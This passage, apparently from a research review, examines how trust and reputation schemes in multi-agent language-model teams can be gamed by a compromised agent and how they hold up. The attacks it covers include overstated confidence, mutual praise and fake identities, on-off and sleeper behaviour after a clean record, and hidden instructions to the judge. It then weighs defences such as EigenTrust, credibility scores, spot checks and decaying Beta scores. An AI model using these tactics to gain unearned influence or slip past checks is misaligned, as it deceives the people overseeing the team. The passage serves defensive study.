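The pattern was less consistent elsewhere. Qwen-2.5-14B answered more algebra questions correctly after a wrong endorsement than after none, which suggests that some of the weaker models were close to guessing. Mammen and colleagues read each answer directly from the model's output probabilities, without letting it write anything first. They conclude that reasoning models are as susceptible as others, but a model that first worked through the question might have noticed that the physician was wrong.

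The effect of a label also depends on who speaks first. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* (Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues, 2026), a leader agent calculated the pressure loss in a water pipe with help from advisers. Misleading advisers insisted on a wrong friction formula, which gives 0.125 pascals instead of the correct 0.32. The leader was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and each condition had at least 30 trials. With one honest adviser and two misleading ones, the leader never accepted the wrong answer if the honest adviser spoke first, but accepted it in 26.7 percent of trials if a misleading adviser did. Presenting the advisers as experts, or giving them personal names, raised that rate further but made almost no difference when the honest adviser spoke first.

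Removing all identities did not help. When the leader could not tell which adviser had said what, it accepted the wrong answer in 77 percent of trials in which a misleading adviser spoke first. Wiesmeier and colleagues suggest that a leader cannot discount a suspicious source when the team is anonymous. Although labels can mislead a leader, it may still need to know which messages came from the same agent.

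In these trials, the leader's instructions warned it about misleading advice. Without the warning, a leader with a single misleading adviser accepted the wrong formula every time, even though the adviser had no special title, so a title could not have raised the rate. GPT-4o and o3-mini, which had the warning, never accepted the wrong formula, but GPT-4o still reached the correct answer in only 62 percent of trials.

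An agent may be able to gain some of the influence of an expert's title just by writing like an expert. Mammen and colleagues compared a model's internal activity when it read answers in the style of a professor with its activity when it read answers in the style of a high-school student, with no titles attached. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activity, the model became less susceptible to wrong answers labelled as coming from experts. A model may therefore represent an expert's title and an expert's way of writing in similar ways.

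### Confidence and persuasive argument

Some teams use an agent's stated confidence in an answer directly in their calculations, so an agent can increase its influence by reporting a higher number.

How much an agent gains by overstating its confidence depends on the formula. If a program multiplies trust by confidence, as in the scheme by Li and colleagues, an agent that reports 1.0 instead of an honest 0.6 increases its weight by two thirds, which is the most it can gain. The gain is much larger if the program treats the reported confidence as the probability that the agent is right and applies the log-odds rule. An agent that reports 99 percent then gets a weight of 4.6, more than the combined weight of five agents that honestly report 70 percent.

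A confidence score can also seem better supported than it is after several agents have repeated it. Suppose a compromised security specialist reports with 95 percent confidence that a change is safe. A second agent accepts the report without examining the code and also reports 95 percent. A coordinator that treats the two reports as independent checks multiplies their odds, 19 to 1 each, and arrives at 99.7 percent, even though nobody has checked the specialist's claim. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar chain that begins with an accidental error. One agent extracts the wrong customer number from a conversation, and the next assumes the number is valid and retrieves another customer's accounts.

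When agents exchange arguments, confident wording can make an agent seem more reliable than it is. In *When collaboration fails* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026), Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues placed one adversarial agent in debates between language models. The agent relied on coherent, confident but misleading arguments, with no hidden commands. They reported that it lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percent and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30 percent. Adding agents, rounds of debate or simple warnings in the prompts did not reliably reduce the damage.

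Kraidia and colleagues found that two common techniques for improving a model's answers could also help an attacker by making a flawed argument seem more credible. In "best-of-N" selection, a model writes several versions of an answer and keeps the best one. In retrieval-augmented generation, it looks up documents and uses them in its answer. Retrieval had this effect even when the documents were a poor match. A team that judges its specialist by how well it argues and how many documents it cites may therefore trust a compromised specialist more as its tools improve.

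Honest agents can also be more persuasive than they are accurate. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes three models that debated what was wrong with plants in photographs, and counts how often each model cited another's reasoning as its reason for changing a verdict. Grok-4.20 was among the least accurate of the three and revised its own verdict in only 1.3 percent of cases, but Qwen-VL cited its reasoning for 324 changes. GPT-4.1 cited Grok-4.20 for 122 changes and Qwen-VL for 145, so Grok-4.20's influence on Qwen-VL may partly reflect how easily Qwen-VL is persuaded.

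Misleading arguments also fail in some cases. In the pipe experiments by Wiesmeier and colleagues, the leader accepted the wrong answer in only 7 percent of trials when the misleading adviser proposed several wrong solutions instead of insisting on one. In a problem about a bending beam, the leader accepted an obviously unsuitable formula in fewer than 10 percent of trials, but it was much more likely to accept one that only swapped two axes. In simple arithmetic, it accepted a wrong division result in half of the trials because it mistook the error for rounding. Confidence seems to work best when the listener can't easily check the claim. Agents are in that position when they consult a specialist, because they ask it about things they cannot judge themselves.

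### Endorsement by other agents

Agents can also learn from one another whom to trust. *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* describes trust as transitive, meaning that an agent is more likely to trust a stranger if an agent it already trusts does too. A good reputation, whether deserved or not, can then spread through a network faster than any single agent could verify it.

Ballot stuffing works where a program averages the ratings. Suppose three honest agents rate a specialist at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If ten accomplices rate it at 1, its average rises to 0.82. One attacker can supply all ten accomplices through a Sybil attack, which means registering many identities and controlling them all. This costs little where registration is free. Both methods matter most where an orchestrator hires agents from an open market, and neither works in a closed team whose operator chooses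 its members.

Two compromised agents in a small team can make a result look more reliable than it is if one produces it and the other "verifies" it. If the coordinator assigns each a reliability of 0.9 and assumes that they work independently, their agreement makes the result look 98.8 percent certain. One provider may supply both agents, in which case an attacker who controls the provider also controls the check.

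The experimental evidence on mutual support is mixed. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* had a moderator choose between two repairs for a faulty phone. Seven analysts favoured the wrong repair. Three engineers favoured the correct one, and the moderator did too at first, but ended up siding with the majority in all four runs. In another of the paper's experiments, a false news story had backing from well-known outlets and many likes and views, while the correction appeared in specialist sources. A summarising agent judged the story true in six of ten runs.

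Wiesmeier and colleagues found that two misleading advisers were less effective than one. They have no firm explanation but suspect that the two supported each other too obviously. The leader had been warned about misleading advice, so the unanimous support may have made it suspicious. A coordinator without that warning might react differently.

Several systems try to prevent false endorsement by giving more weight to ratings from agents that are themselves trusted. The best-known method is EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks. It works in three steps:

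1. Each agent counts its good and bad experiences with every other agent and subtracts the bad from the good. A negative result becomes zero.
2. Each agent's results are scaled so that they add up to 1. An agent therefore has a fixed amount of trust to give away and can't gain influence by handing out higher marks.
3. A program calculates each agent's global trust by adding up the ratings it received, each multiplied by the global trust of the agent that gave it.

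The third step is circular, because every score depends on the others. The program therefore starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. The full formula includes one more term:

global trust of j = (1 − a) × sum over all agents i of (i's rating of j × i's global trust) + a × p(j)

Here p(j) is the share of a fixed amount of trust that the operator assigns to agent j. The operator divides this amount among a few "pre-trusted" agents that it has reason to believe are honest. The number a determines how much of the total trust goes back to those agents in each round.

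An extended version of the software team shows why the method needs pre-trusted agents. Four honest reviewers each divide their trust equally among the other three and the security specialist, which has behaved well towards them. The specialist is compromised and gives all its trust to a partner that no honest agent has rated. The partner gives all its trust back. Without pre-trusted agents (a = 0), a quarter of the honest reviewers' trust flows to the specialist in each round, and none of it returns. If all six agents start with equal trust, the pair holds 96 percent of the total after ten rounds, and its share approaches 100 percent.

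Now suppose the operator makes the four honest reviewers pre-trusted and sets a to 0.2. The pair's share settles at 50 percent, with 27.8 percent for the specialist and 22.2 percent for its partner. Each honest reviewer has 12.5 percent. If the specialist had given its trust to the honest reviewers instead of its partner, it would have had 16.7 percent. The pre-trusted agents prevent a complete takeover, but mutual praise still makes the compromised specialist the most trusted agent in the team.

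Extra identities don't help the attacker here. A hundred fake partners would have to share the same 50 percent, because trust enters the group only through the honest reviewers' ratings of the specialist. With a simple average, every additional partner's rating would count. But EigenTrust's protection depends on which agents the operator chooses to pre-trust, before the system has any ratings. If the operator also includes the specialist among them, with an equal share, the pair ends up with 60 percent. EigenTrust also takes the honest reviewers' ratings as they are, and a specialist can earn those ratings by doing good work on tasks that the attacker doesn't care about.

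### A record built on easy work

Suppose the security specialist has reviewed 100 changes. It judged 95 routine changes correctly but approved the other five, which all contained a serious flaw. Its recorded accuracy is 95 percent, which gives it a weight of 2.94 under the log-odds rule. Three colleagues with a reliability of 0.7 each have a combined weight of 2.54, so the specialist outvotes them even on changes with serious flaws, where its actual reliability is zero.

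The four generalists together can still overrule the specialist, but all four spot a given flaw only 24 percent of the time. After another 54 routine changes without a mistake, the specialist's record is 149 out of 154, or just under 96.8 percent, and its weight exceeds that of the four generalists combined. They can then no longer overrule it, even though it has not become any better at finding serious flaws.

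This calculation assumes that somebody discovers and records the five mistakes. A missed security flaw may go unnoticed for years. Until the mistakes are found, the specialist's record is 100 out of 100, and the log-odds rule gives it infinite weight. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record, which lowers the specialist's estimated reliability to 101 out of 102. Its weight is then 4.62, which is still enough to outvote the four generalists.

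An honest agent with the same results on the same cases would earn the same score. The score is an accurate average over a mixture of tasks, and it is inflated only when the team applies it to a task that is rare in that mixture. An attacker can exploit this by waiting for such a task. It can also influence the mixture if its agent card attracts simple tasks. The attack may not be worth the effort, since the agent has to do useful work in the meantime.

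### Trust from another field, another version or no record at all

A single score also carries trust from one field into another. Nearly all the past work of the specialist in the earlier example might concern web forms, where it is right 95 percent of the time. Its vote on a cryptography question would then have a weight of about 2.94, although it is right only 60 percent of the time in that field, which justifies a weight of only 0.41. It could then outvote three generalists who are each more likely to be right.

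*Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* treats trust as specific to a context and describes a "discriminatory attack" that exploits a general score. The attacker performs well for some agents or services and badly for others. If the satisfied agents provide most of the ratings, the victims' complaints barely affect the average. For example, a compromised specialist could review web forms perfectly but deliberately make errors when it reviews cryptography.

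An agent can also appear reliable because of work that an earlier version did. A trust score is usually attached to an agent's name, so if a provider replaces the model or instructions behind that name and the team keeps the old score, the new version gets credit it did not earn. *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* discusses the same problem with cars that download software updates. An insider at the supplier could plant a fault in an update, and the paper argues that the car should build up trust in the new version before letting it control critical functions.

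Newcomers have no record, so the team has to assign them a starting score. If that is the top score, as in the scheme by Li and colleagues, a compromised newcomer has full influence without any preparation. High starting scores also encourage "whitewashing", in which an agent with a bad reputation leaves and returns under a new identity. An agent whose score has dropped to 0.3 gains from this whenever newcomers start above 0.3. The operator could remove the incentive by starting everyone at the bottom, but honest newcomers might then struggle to earn enough trust to take part fully.

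## The case for weighting agents by measured reliability

An agent can seem more trustworthy through claims, titles, confident wording and praise because nobody checks its answers. If the operator records how often each agent is right and weights it by that record, an agent no longer gains influence from an exaggerated agent card or an expert's title.

Giving every agent an equal vote would also remove an overrated agent's extra influence, but it fails when most of the agents are bad. Suppose three of the five reviewers in the software team work for an attacker and vote together, while the two honest ones are each right 70 percent of the time. With equal votes, the team gets every targeted question wrong. If the operator has found by measurement that the attacker's three reviewers are no better than guessing, the log-odds rule gives them a weight of zero, and the team is right 70 percent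 of the time.

Measured weights have had a similar effect with real models. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, combined three strong language models with five simulated experts that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. A majority vote answered 71.6 percent of the economics questions correctly. Weights based on each member's earlier results in economics raised this to 88.9 percent. This setup favoured measurement because the simulated experts were as wrong on the questions used to set the weights as on the later ones.

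### Credibility scores that follow the team's results

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, describe a system that learns each agent's reliability while the team works. Every agent starts with a credibility score of, for example, 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each question then goes through five steps:

1. The agents write their answers. In most versions, they also read some of one another's messages and revise.
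2. A coordinator combines the answers, giving more weight to agents with higher scores. It can be a language model that sees the scores. It can also be a program that turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, calculates a weighted average and picks the answer closest to it.
3. A judge, usually another language model, gives the team a reward between −1 and 1 for the final answer.
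4. The system estimates how much each agent contributed to that answer.
5. It updates each agent's score.

The update is a multiplication:

new score = old score × (1 + rate × contribution × reward)

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings, can estimate each agent's contribution. It is the average change in the team's reward when that agent joins, taken over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. For example, three agents vote, two correctly and one wrongly, and the reward is 1 for a correct result, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a tie or an empty team. Each correct agent then has a Shapley value of 0.83 and the wrong one has −0.67. Apart from rounding, the three values add up to the team's reward of 1.

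With five agents, a program has to evaluate 32 possible teams for every question. For agents that talk to one another, each team would also need its own discussion, so Ebrahimi and colleagues use the judge instead. It reads the messages and the final answer and assigns each agent a share of the responsibility for the result.

The printed formula moves scores in the wrong direction if it uses Shapley values after a failure. If two of the three agents are wrong, the team's reward is −1 and the correct agent's Shapley value is 0.67. Multiplying the reward by each agent's Shapley value lowers the correct agent's score and raises the scores of the agents that caused the failure. The judge's shares avoid this problem because they are zero or positive. The scores in the paper's worked examples follow a slightly different rule, which first subtracts an equal share (0.2 in a team of five) from each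 contribution.

Scores change slowly under either rule. At a rate of 0.1, which matches those examples, an agent with a contribution of 0.2 needs about 35 successes to double its score under the printed formula, and about 35 failures to halve it. An agent with a contribution of 0.8 loses half its score after nine failures. If the system subtracts the equal share first, the agent with a contribution of 0.8 loses half its score after 12 failures, and the score of the agent with a contribution of 0.2 never changes. A compromised specialist with a full score could therefore cause eight failures in a row and keep more than half of that score.

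### How credibility scores performed

Ebrahimi and colleagues told three agents in each team of five to slip in subtle errors, then compared the same coordinator with and without scores. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using scores raised the accuracy of a LLaMA 3.2 3B team from 23 to about 42 percent when the agents sat in a chain and talked only to their neighbours. It raised a Qwen2.5 7B team's accuracy from 65 to 75.5 percent when randomly chosen pairs exchanged messages. On exam questions in maths and statistics, accuracy with scores stayed near 31 percent whether the team had one adversary or four, while simpler methods never got above 24 percent.

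Scores made performance worse in one setting. A chain of Mistral 7B agents fell 7 percentage points, to 77 percent, on open-ended research questions.

Plain majority voting beat the credibility scores on GSM8K, even though most of the agents were adversaries. Ebrahimi and colleagues suspect that the judge made more mistakes when assigning contributions to long chains of mathematical reasoning. They also noticed that adversaries sometimes switched to the correct answer during a discussion, which helps explain how a vote with an adversarial majority can succeed. A real attacker would have no reason to switch, so these tests probably overstate how well both methods would work in practice.

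The agents also ran on small models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, which the researchers chose partly because such models are easy to mislead. Discussion itself may have caused some of the errors. On GSM8K, the LLaMA team was right 54 percent of the time with neither discussion nor scores, but only 47.5 percent with random pairs and scores. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the team did better with random pairs and scores, getting 40 percent right compared with 27 percent without discussion or scores.

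### Trust weights from questions with known answers

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* measures reliability more directly. The operator slips in questions whose answers it already knows and scores each agent on its first answer, before the others can influence it. The paper tests three versions of this defence:

- **Warm-up:** the agents answer ten questions before the real work begins. An agent's weight is its accuracy squared, so 80 percent accuracy gives a weight of 0.64. The weight then stays fixed.
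- **Random updates:** every agent starts at 0.5, and the operator updates the weights on a random 20 percent of the real questions. The agents cannot tell which ones count.
- **Both:** the warm-up sets the starting weights and the random updates adjust them.

The operator attaches each agent's weight to its messages. The researchers tested these defences against a static attacker, which always defends a wrong answer, and an adaptive one, which answers correctly during the warm-up and attacks afterwards. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of honest agents that the attacker turned from a right answer to a wrong one.

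| Model | No defence | Random updates, static attacker | Warm-up, static attacker | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Both, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

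Ten questions were enough to cut the static attacker's success rate by half or more in every model. This is the best evidence for measured weights, because the defence needed so few questions and the attacker was persuasive. Random updates alone also helped, except with MiniMax-M2.5.

The adaptive attacker reversed the result. When weights were fixed after the warm-up, it did much better against every model than an attacker in a team without weights. Adding random updates removed most of that advantage, but GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5 still did worse than with no defence. The comparison is fair because an attacker gains nothing from good behaviour in a team that keeps no scores.

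The updates take time to work. An attacker with a perfect warm-up starts with a weight of 1.00, which the paper's update rule lowers to 0.92 after one checked error, 0.78 after two and 0.61 after three. The operator checks one question in five, so three checked errors take about 15 questions on average. Until then, the attacker ranks above an honest agent that answered eight of the ten warm-up questions correctly.

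Ranking matters because the prompt tells agents to rank one another by trust and follow the highest-ranked agents instead of the majority. This helps in a team where most agents are bad, but it also lets a compromised agent that has reached the top decide the answer. The weights alone would not give it that control. In a fully connected team of six, four honest peers with weights of 0.64 each have a combined weight of 2.56, against 1.00 for the attacker. The prompt also asks for a weighted tally, so its two rules can produce different answers.

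GPT-OSS-120B was the hardest model to mislead when no defence was in place, but the easiest once the attacker had earned a top weight. It may have followed the instruction more closely than the other models did. A later section covers how language models read trust scores in general.

An attacker could also answer correctly on its own and then argue for a wrong answer once the discussion starts. Its weight would never fall, because only the first answer counts towards the score. The experiments did not include this attack.

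### From accuracy to weight

The formula that turns accuracy into weight also determines how much influence a high score gives. Weighting the software team's votes by squared accuracy would give a specialist with 97 percent accuracy a weight of 0.94, against 0.49 for each generalist. The specialist would need two allies to win, as it would under equal votes, and even a perfect record would not let it decide alone. Under the log-odds rule, 97 percent accuracy is enough for the specialist to outvote all four generalists combined.

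Squaring accuracy also gives too much weight to agents that guess. On yes-or-no questions, such an agent gets a weight of 0.25, about half that of a generalist, although its vote contains no information. *CauTion* (2026), a method that combines a language model with statistical algorithms to work out what causes what, avoids this by counting only accuracy above chance. It subtracts 0.5 from each source's accuracy and, by default, cubes the result. A source that guesses then gets no weight unless the other source does no better. But if the software team used this formula, the specialist would have 13 times the weight of a generalist. Formulas that exclude guessers can therefore give more power to the agent with the best score, even if it doesn't deserve that score.

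The operator may not need a formula if the agents can judge one another's records. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) gave language models a history of past interactions with four peers and asked which peer was the most reliable. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, most models picked the right peer more than 90 percent of the time. On the harder GPQA questions, two small Qwen3 models did so only 40 to 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. An attacker that behaved well throughout the history would presumably have looked as reliable as an honest agent.

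### Scoring stated confidence

A scoring rule penalises an agent for exaggerating its confidence, which a count of right and wrong answers does not do. It scores each forecast based on the probability that the agent assigned to the answer that turned out to be right. If the rule is "proper", an agent gets the best expected score by reporting what it really believes.

The logarithmic rule is the best-known example. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the right answer, so 0 is perfect and lower numbers are worse. An agent that is right 70 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions averages −0.61 if it always reports 70 percent confidence. If it always reports 99 percent, it scores slightly better on the questions it gets right but −4.6 on each one it gets wrong, and its average falls to −1.39. Reporting too little confidence also lowers the average, to −0.69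 if the agent always reports 50 percent.

Zheng and Zhang use this rule in a version of Cooke's method, which Roger Cooke developed for combining the forecasts of human experts. Each model first answers "seed" questions with known answers and reports a probability for every option. The program averages its logarithmic scores within each subject and turns the average into a weight:

weight in a subject = exp(average score) / sum of exp(average score) over all models

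The final answer is the option with the highest weighted average probability. For the agent in the example, honest reports give exp(−0.61), or 0.54, before the division. Always claiming 99 percent gives 0.25, so exaggeration reduces the agent's influence by more than half. Under the log-odds rule, the same exaggeration would increase its influence.

The benefit of weighting depends on how much the models differ in quality. With three strong models of similar quality, all the methods performed about equally well, and a majority vote was slightly ahead on MMLU, an older and easier exam set. With seven models of mixed quality, Cooke's method answered 87.8 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 84.2 percent for a majority vote and 88.0 percent for the best single model. Its advantage over the best model was that it made fewer confident mistakes. It was wrong with more than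 70 percent confidence on 1.8 percent of questions, compared with 3.3 percent for that model and 5.0 percent for the majority vote.

### Separate scores for separate subjects

If an agent has a single score, trust it earns on web forms also applies to cryptography, as in the earlier example. Keeping one score per subject prevents this. In the economics test by Zheng and Zhang, giving each model a single weight for all subjects scored 84.7 percent, because the corrupted experts' reliability in other subjects kept up their influence in economics. Separate weights for each subject scored 85.8 percent when based on accuracy and 88.9 percent when logarithmic. With separate weights, the corrupted experts also kept their influence in subjects where they were reliable, so the team still benefited from their knowledge.

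However, splitting the record by subject leaves less evidence for each score. On MMLU-Pro with the seven mixed models, separate weights did slightly worse than a single weight when there were only five seed questions per subject (85.9 against 86.5 percent). With fifty per subject, they did better (87.4 against 86.8 percent).

The operator also has to choose which subjects to score separately. Separate scores do not help if cryptography and web forms are both scored under "security". An attacker that errs only on one unusual kind of flaw can go undetected in almost any category large enough to measure.

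### Short records

An agent that has answered ten out of ten questions correctly may be excellent or lucky. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as before, gives an estimate of 11/12, or 0.917. This is the mean of a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each reliability is after the ten results if every value seemed equally likely beforehand. The true reliability has a 95 percent probability of exceeding the distribution's 5 percent lower bound, which is only 0.76.

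Under the log-odds rule, the mean gives the agent a weight of 2.40 and the lower bound gives 1.16, so a cautious operator who used the lower bound would cut the agent's influence by about half. The warm-up in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* does not make this correction, and ten correct answers give an agent the maximum weight of 1.00.

A more cautious estimate of reliability slows the attack. To outvote the four generalists in the software team, the specialist needs a credited reliability of about 0.967. It reaches that after 29 flawless results if the operator uses the mean, and after 90 if the operator uses the lower bound. But at the volume Cloudflare reported, about 109 full reviews an hour, an operator that checked one review in five would collect 90 results in just over four hours.

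Chance also affects the individual results. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites studies in which an agent's benchmark score moved by several points when researchers repeated the test. It also notes that an agent that passes a task once in five attempts can look the same as one that passes every time if the operator tests each only once. A small gap between two agents' scores may therefore be due to chance, but a rule that follows the top-ranked agent still gives control to the one that scored higher.

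### Who knows the right answer?

The main objection to weighting agents by measured reliability is that measuring it requires knowing which answers are right. A team consults a security specialist because the other agents cannot judge security questions. If the operator had a reliable source of correct answers, it could use that source instead of the specialist. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that giving the task directly to a stronger judge might work better than running the team.

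The objection is weaker when checking an answer is easier than producing it, or when the operator needs to check only a sample. A program can run tests on code that it could not have written. Some answers also become known later, so the operator can score a forecast after the event. But many security questions fit neither description, because a reviewer that reports no flaws gives the operator nothing to test.

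A weak judge produces unreliable scores. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced the GPT-4o mini judge with LLaMA 3.2 3B, the Qwen team's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54 percent. The weaker judge misjudged contributions and sometimes returned only two scores for a team of five.

GPT-4o mini also judged code poorly. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it received a reference solution and test functions but gave full marks to many wrong programs. A single LLaMA agent solved 32 percent of a 50-problem sample before any discussion. The team with credibility scores solved 16 percent when its agents were linked in a chain and 12 percent when they were linked at random. Running the tests would have given the judge a firmer basis for its marks.

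A judge may also penalise only some of the adversarial agents. In one of the paper's examples, a team of two honest and three adversarial agents answered an exam question wrongly. Two of the adversaries each lost 2 percent of their score, but the third adversary and both honest agents lost nothing.

A compromised agent could also try to mislead the judge through its messages, which the judge has to read to assign contributions. It could claim credit for a success, blame a failure on another agent or hide an instruction to the judge. Ebrahimi and colleagues keep the contribution scores secret from the agents to discourage such gaming, but an agent can still try these tactics without seeing its score. They warn that adversaries more sophisticated than theirs might evade the system.

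A compromised judge would be worse than a compromised specialist, because it sets everyone's weight. If it reported every answer as a failure and divided the blame equally among the four honest agents, each of them would lose half its score within 28 questions under the printed formula, while the fifth agent would keep its full score. The system has no score for the judge that could reveal this, so the operator would have to test the judge separately, on cases where the operator already knows the right answer and who was responsible for it.

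Another approach tries to do without known answers. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) belongs to a line of research that estimates the truth from the pattern of agreement between agents, while allowing that some may depend on one another. But agreement favours the attacker if most of the agents are bad and hide their connection, which is the same situation that made equal votes fail.

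### What random checks can catch

Known-answer questions don't rely on the judge. They work well against an agent that is often wrong, whether through incompetence or sabotage. If a reviewer gets half of its cases wrong and the operator checks one case in five, the first recorded error comes after about ten cases on average. Checking at random times also prevents an attacker from behaving well only when it knows a check is due.

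Planted questions work badly against an attacker that chooses its targets. If the operator plants an ordinary flaw in a change to test the security specialist, a compromised specialist can report it and gain trust. It needs to stay silent only about the flaw that the attacker wants in the product, which the operator cannot plant because nobody else knows about it. Planted questions therefore measure an agent's ability but give little evidence of how it will behave when the attacker has an interest in the result. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* acknowledges that an attacker could target specific decisions that the warm-up questions do not cover.

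A correct answer does not show that the agent worked it out properly, either. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* points out that a benchmark scores an agent that invented a plausible value the same as one that calculated it. Its study of 174 professional and command-line tasks found substantial failures of this and other kinds despite good scores. An agent that has been guessing well may fail when the tasks change.

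The operator could instead re-examine a random sample of real decisions, which might include the attacker's targets. This takes a lot of work, since somebody has to redo the specialist's reviews. At Cloudflare's volume, re-examining one review in five would add about 15,700 security reviews a month. One in a hundred would add about 790, but if the attacker wanted five particular flaws to get through, the chance of examining any of them would be only 5 percent.

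Suppose the operator can check only one in five changes. In the earlier example, the specialist reviews 1,000 changes and errs only on the five that matter to the attacker. The sample has a 67 percent chance of including at least one of those five. If it includes exactly one, the specialist's record is 199 correct out of 200. Its mean estimated reliability is 0.990, and even the cautious lower bound is about 0.977, so the specialist can still outvote the four generalists. The operator has found the attack, but would leave the specialist in control by only updating the average.

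## The case for trust that fades, falls quickly and has a ceiling

If random checks catch the security specialist attacking in one of 200 reviews, its average score barely drops and it can still outvote the whole team. Several designers of reputation systems therefore argue that a trust score is useful only if an old record cannot protect an agent that misbehaves now. They give old evidence less weight and make a bad act lower trust more than a good act raises it. A ceiling on any one agent's weight serves the same purpose.

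The problem is older than AI agents. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through, but the case showed that a seller can build a good reputation and then use it to commit a single fraud.

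### The Beta score and its forgetting factor

Jøsang and Ismail calculate trust from the number of good acts, r, and bad acts, s:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

This is the Beta mean from the previous section, with its one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so an agent without a record starts at 0.5. ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) point out that the basic model assumes an agent's probability of success never changes, which is false for a sleeper agent. After 100 good acts, an agent scores 0.990 and needs 101 bad acts in a row to fall below 0.5.

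The remedy is a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1. Before adding each new result, the program multiplies both old totals by this factor. With a factor of 0.9, the latest act counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9 and the one before that as 0.81. These weights never add up to more than 10, so a thousand good acts protect an agent no better than a hundred. Trust in the agent with 100 good acts now falls below 0.5 after seven bad ones.

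The factor also limits how high a score can rise, which matters if the team uses the log-odds rule to turn scores into votes:

| Forgetting factor | Highest possible score | Highest possible weight | Bad acts in a row that bring a long perfect record below 0.5 | Good acts that reduce an old bad act to less than a tenth of its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.857 | 1.79 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.917 | 2.40 | 7 | 22 |
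| 0.97 | 0.972 | 3.54 | 23 | 76 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 4.62 | 69 | 230 |

The four generalists in the software team have a combined weight of 3.39. With a factor of 0.9, the specialist can't outvote them alone, however good its record, but with a factor of 0.97 it can.

### What a short memory forgives

Forgetting also helps the attacker. After the seven bad acts, the specialist's score is 0.48, and one good act lifts it back above 0.5. Even an agent whose past acts were all bad needs only seven good ones to get above 0.5. The 22 good acts that nearly erase a bad one would take 12 minutes at Cloudflare's volume.

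This is the opening for an on-off attack. To counter it in file-sharing and similar networks, Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, add a term for sudden changes to the score:

trust = a × current behaviour + b × past behaviour + c × (current − past)

c is larger when behaviour gets worse than when it improves. Suppose a and b are both 0.5, and c is 0.9 for a fall and 0.1 for a rise. If an agent's rating drops from 0.95 to 0.5, its trust falls to 0.32 straight away. If its rating rises from 0.5 to 0.95, its trust is 0.77. Without the c term, trust would be 0.725 in both cases.

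TrustGuard can also give bad periods more weight in the history. An agent with ratings of 0.9 and 0.3 in two periods has an ordinary average of 0.6, but weighting each rating in inverse proportion to its size lowers the average to 0.45. This only works while the bad period is still on record, so Srivatsa and colleagues designed TrustGuard to keep long histories in compressed form. Three stored numbers can summarise the last seven periods, with the most detail for the most recent.

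An operator can also let evidence fade with time, so that an agent cannot rely on work it did months ago. *Deliberative Curation*, a protocol for knowledge bases that several agents maintain, does this to stop "stale reputation from conferring permanent authority". But the protocol shrinks good and bad evidence by the same proportion, so an inactive agent's score stays the same and only its uncertainty grows. Suppose an agent has 99 good acts and 9 bad ones, and all its evidence, including the imaginary acts, fades to a tenth. Its score is 0.909 before and after, while the cautious 5 percent lower bound falls from 0.86 to 0.74. Fading therefore reduces the agent's influence only if the operator uses the lower bound.

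Neither kind of fading corrects for a record built on easy work. Jøsang and Ismail address this by giving important transactions more weight. In the earlier example, the specialist judged 95 routine changes correctly and missed five serious flaws, which gives it a Beta score of 0.94. If a serious case counts 20 times as much as a routine one, its score falls to 0.49. This works only if the operator knows which cases are serious and finds out that the specialist missed the flaws.

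The score does work with language models when the misconduct is steady. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five models negotiate in a series of games while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. After each game, the models counted one another's good and bad acts, and a program computed Beta scores with a forgetting factor. The scores exposed the saboteur reliably in every condition. But the saboteur obstructed agreement from the first game, so the experiment does not show how quickly the scores would expose an agent that behaves well at first.

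### Making a bad act cost more

DynaTrust, the scheme by Li and colleagues, is a defence built specifically against sleeper agents. It starts from the same Beta score but makes bad acts count for more:

- After a safe act, good evidence rises by c.
- After an unsafe act, bad evidence rises by c × penalty.
- Trust is the good evidence divided by all the evidence.

The number c is larger for sensitive tasks such as writing code. Li and colleagues say only that the penalty is much greater than 1. The examples here set the penalty to 10 and c to 1, and use the usual imaginary success and failure.

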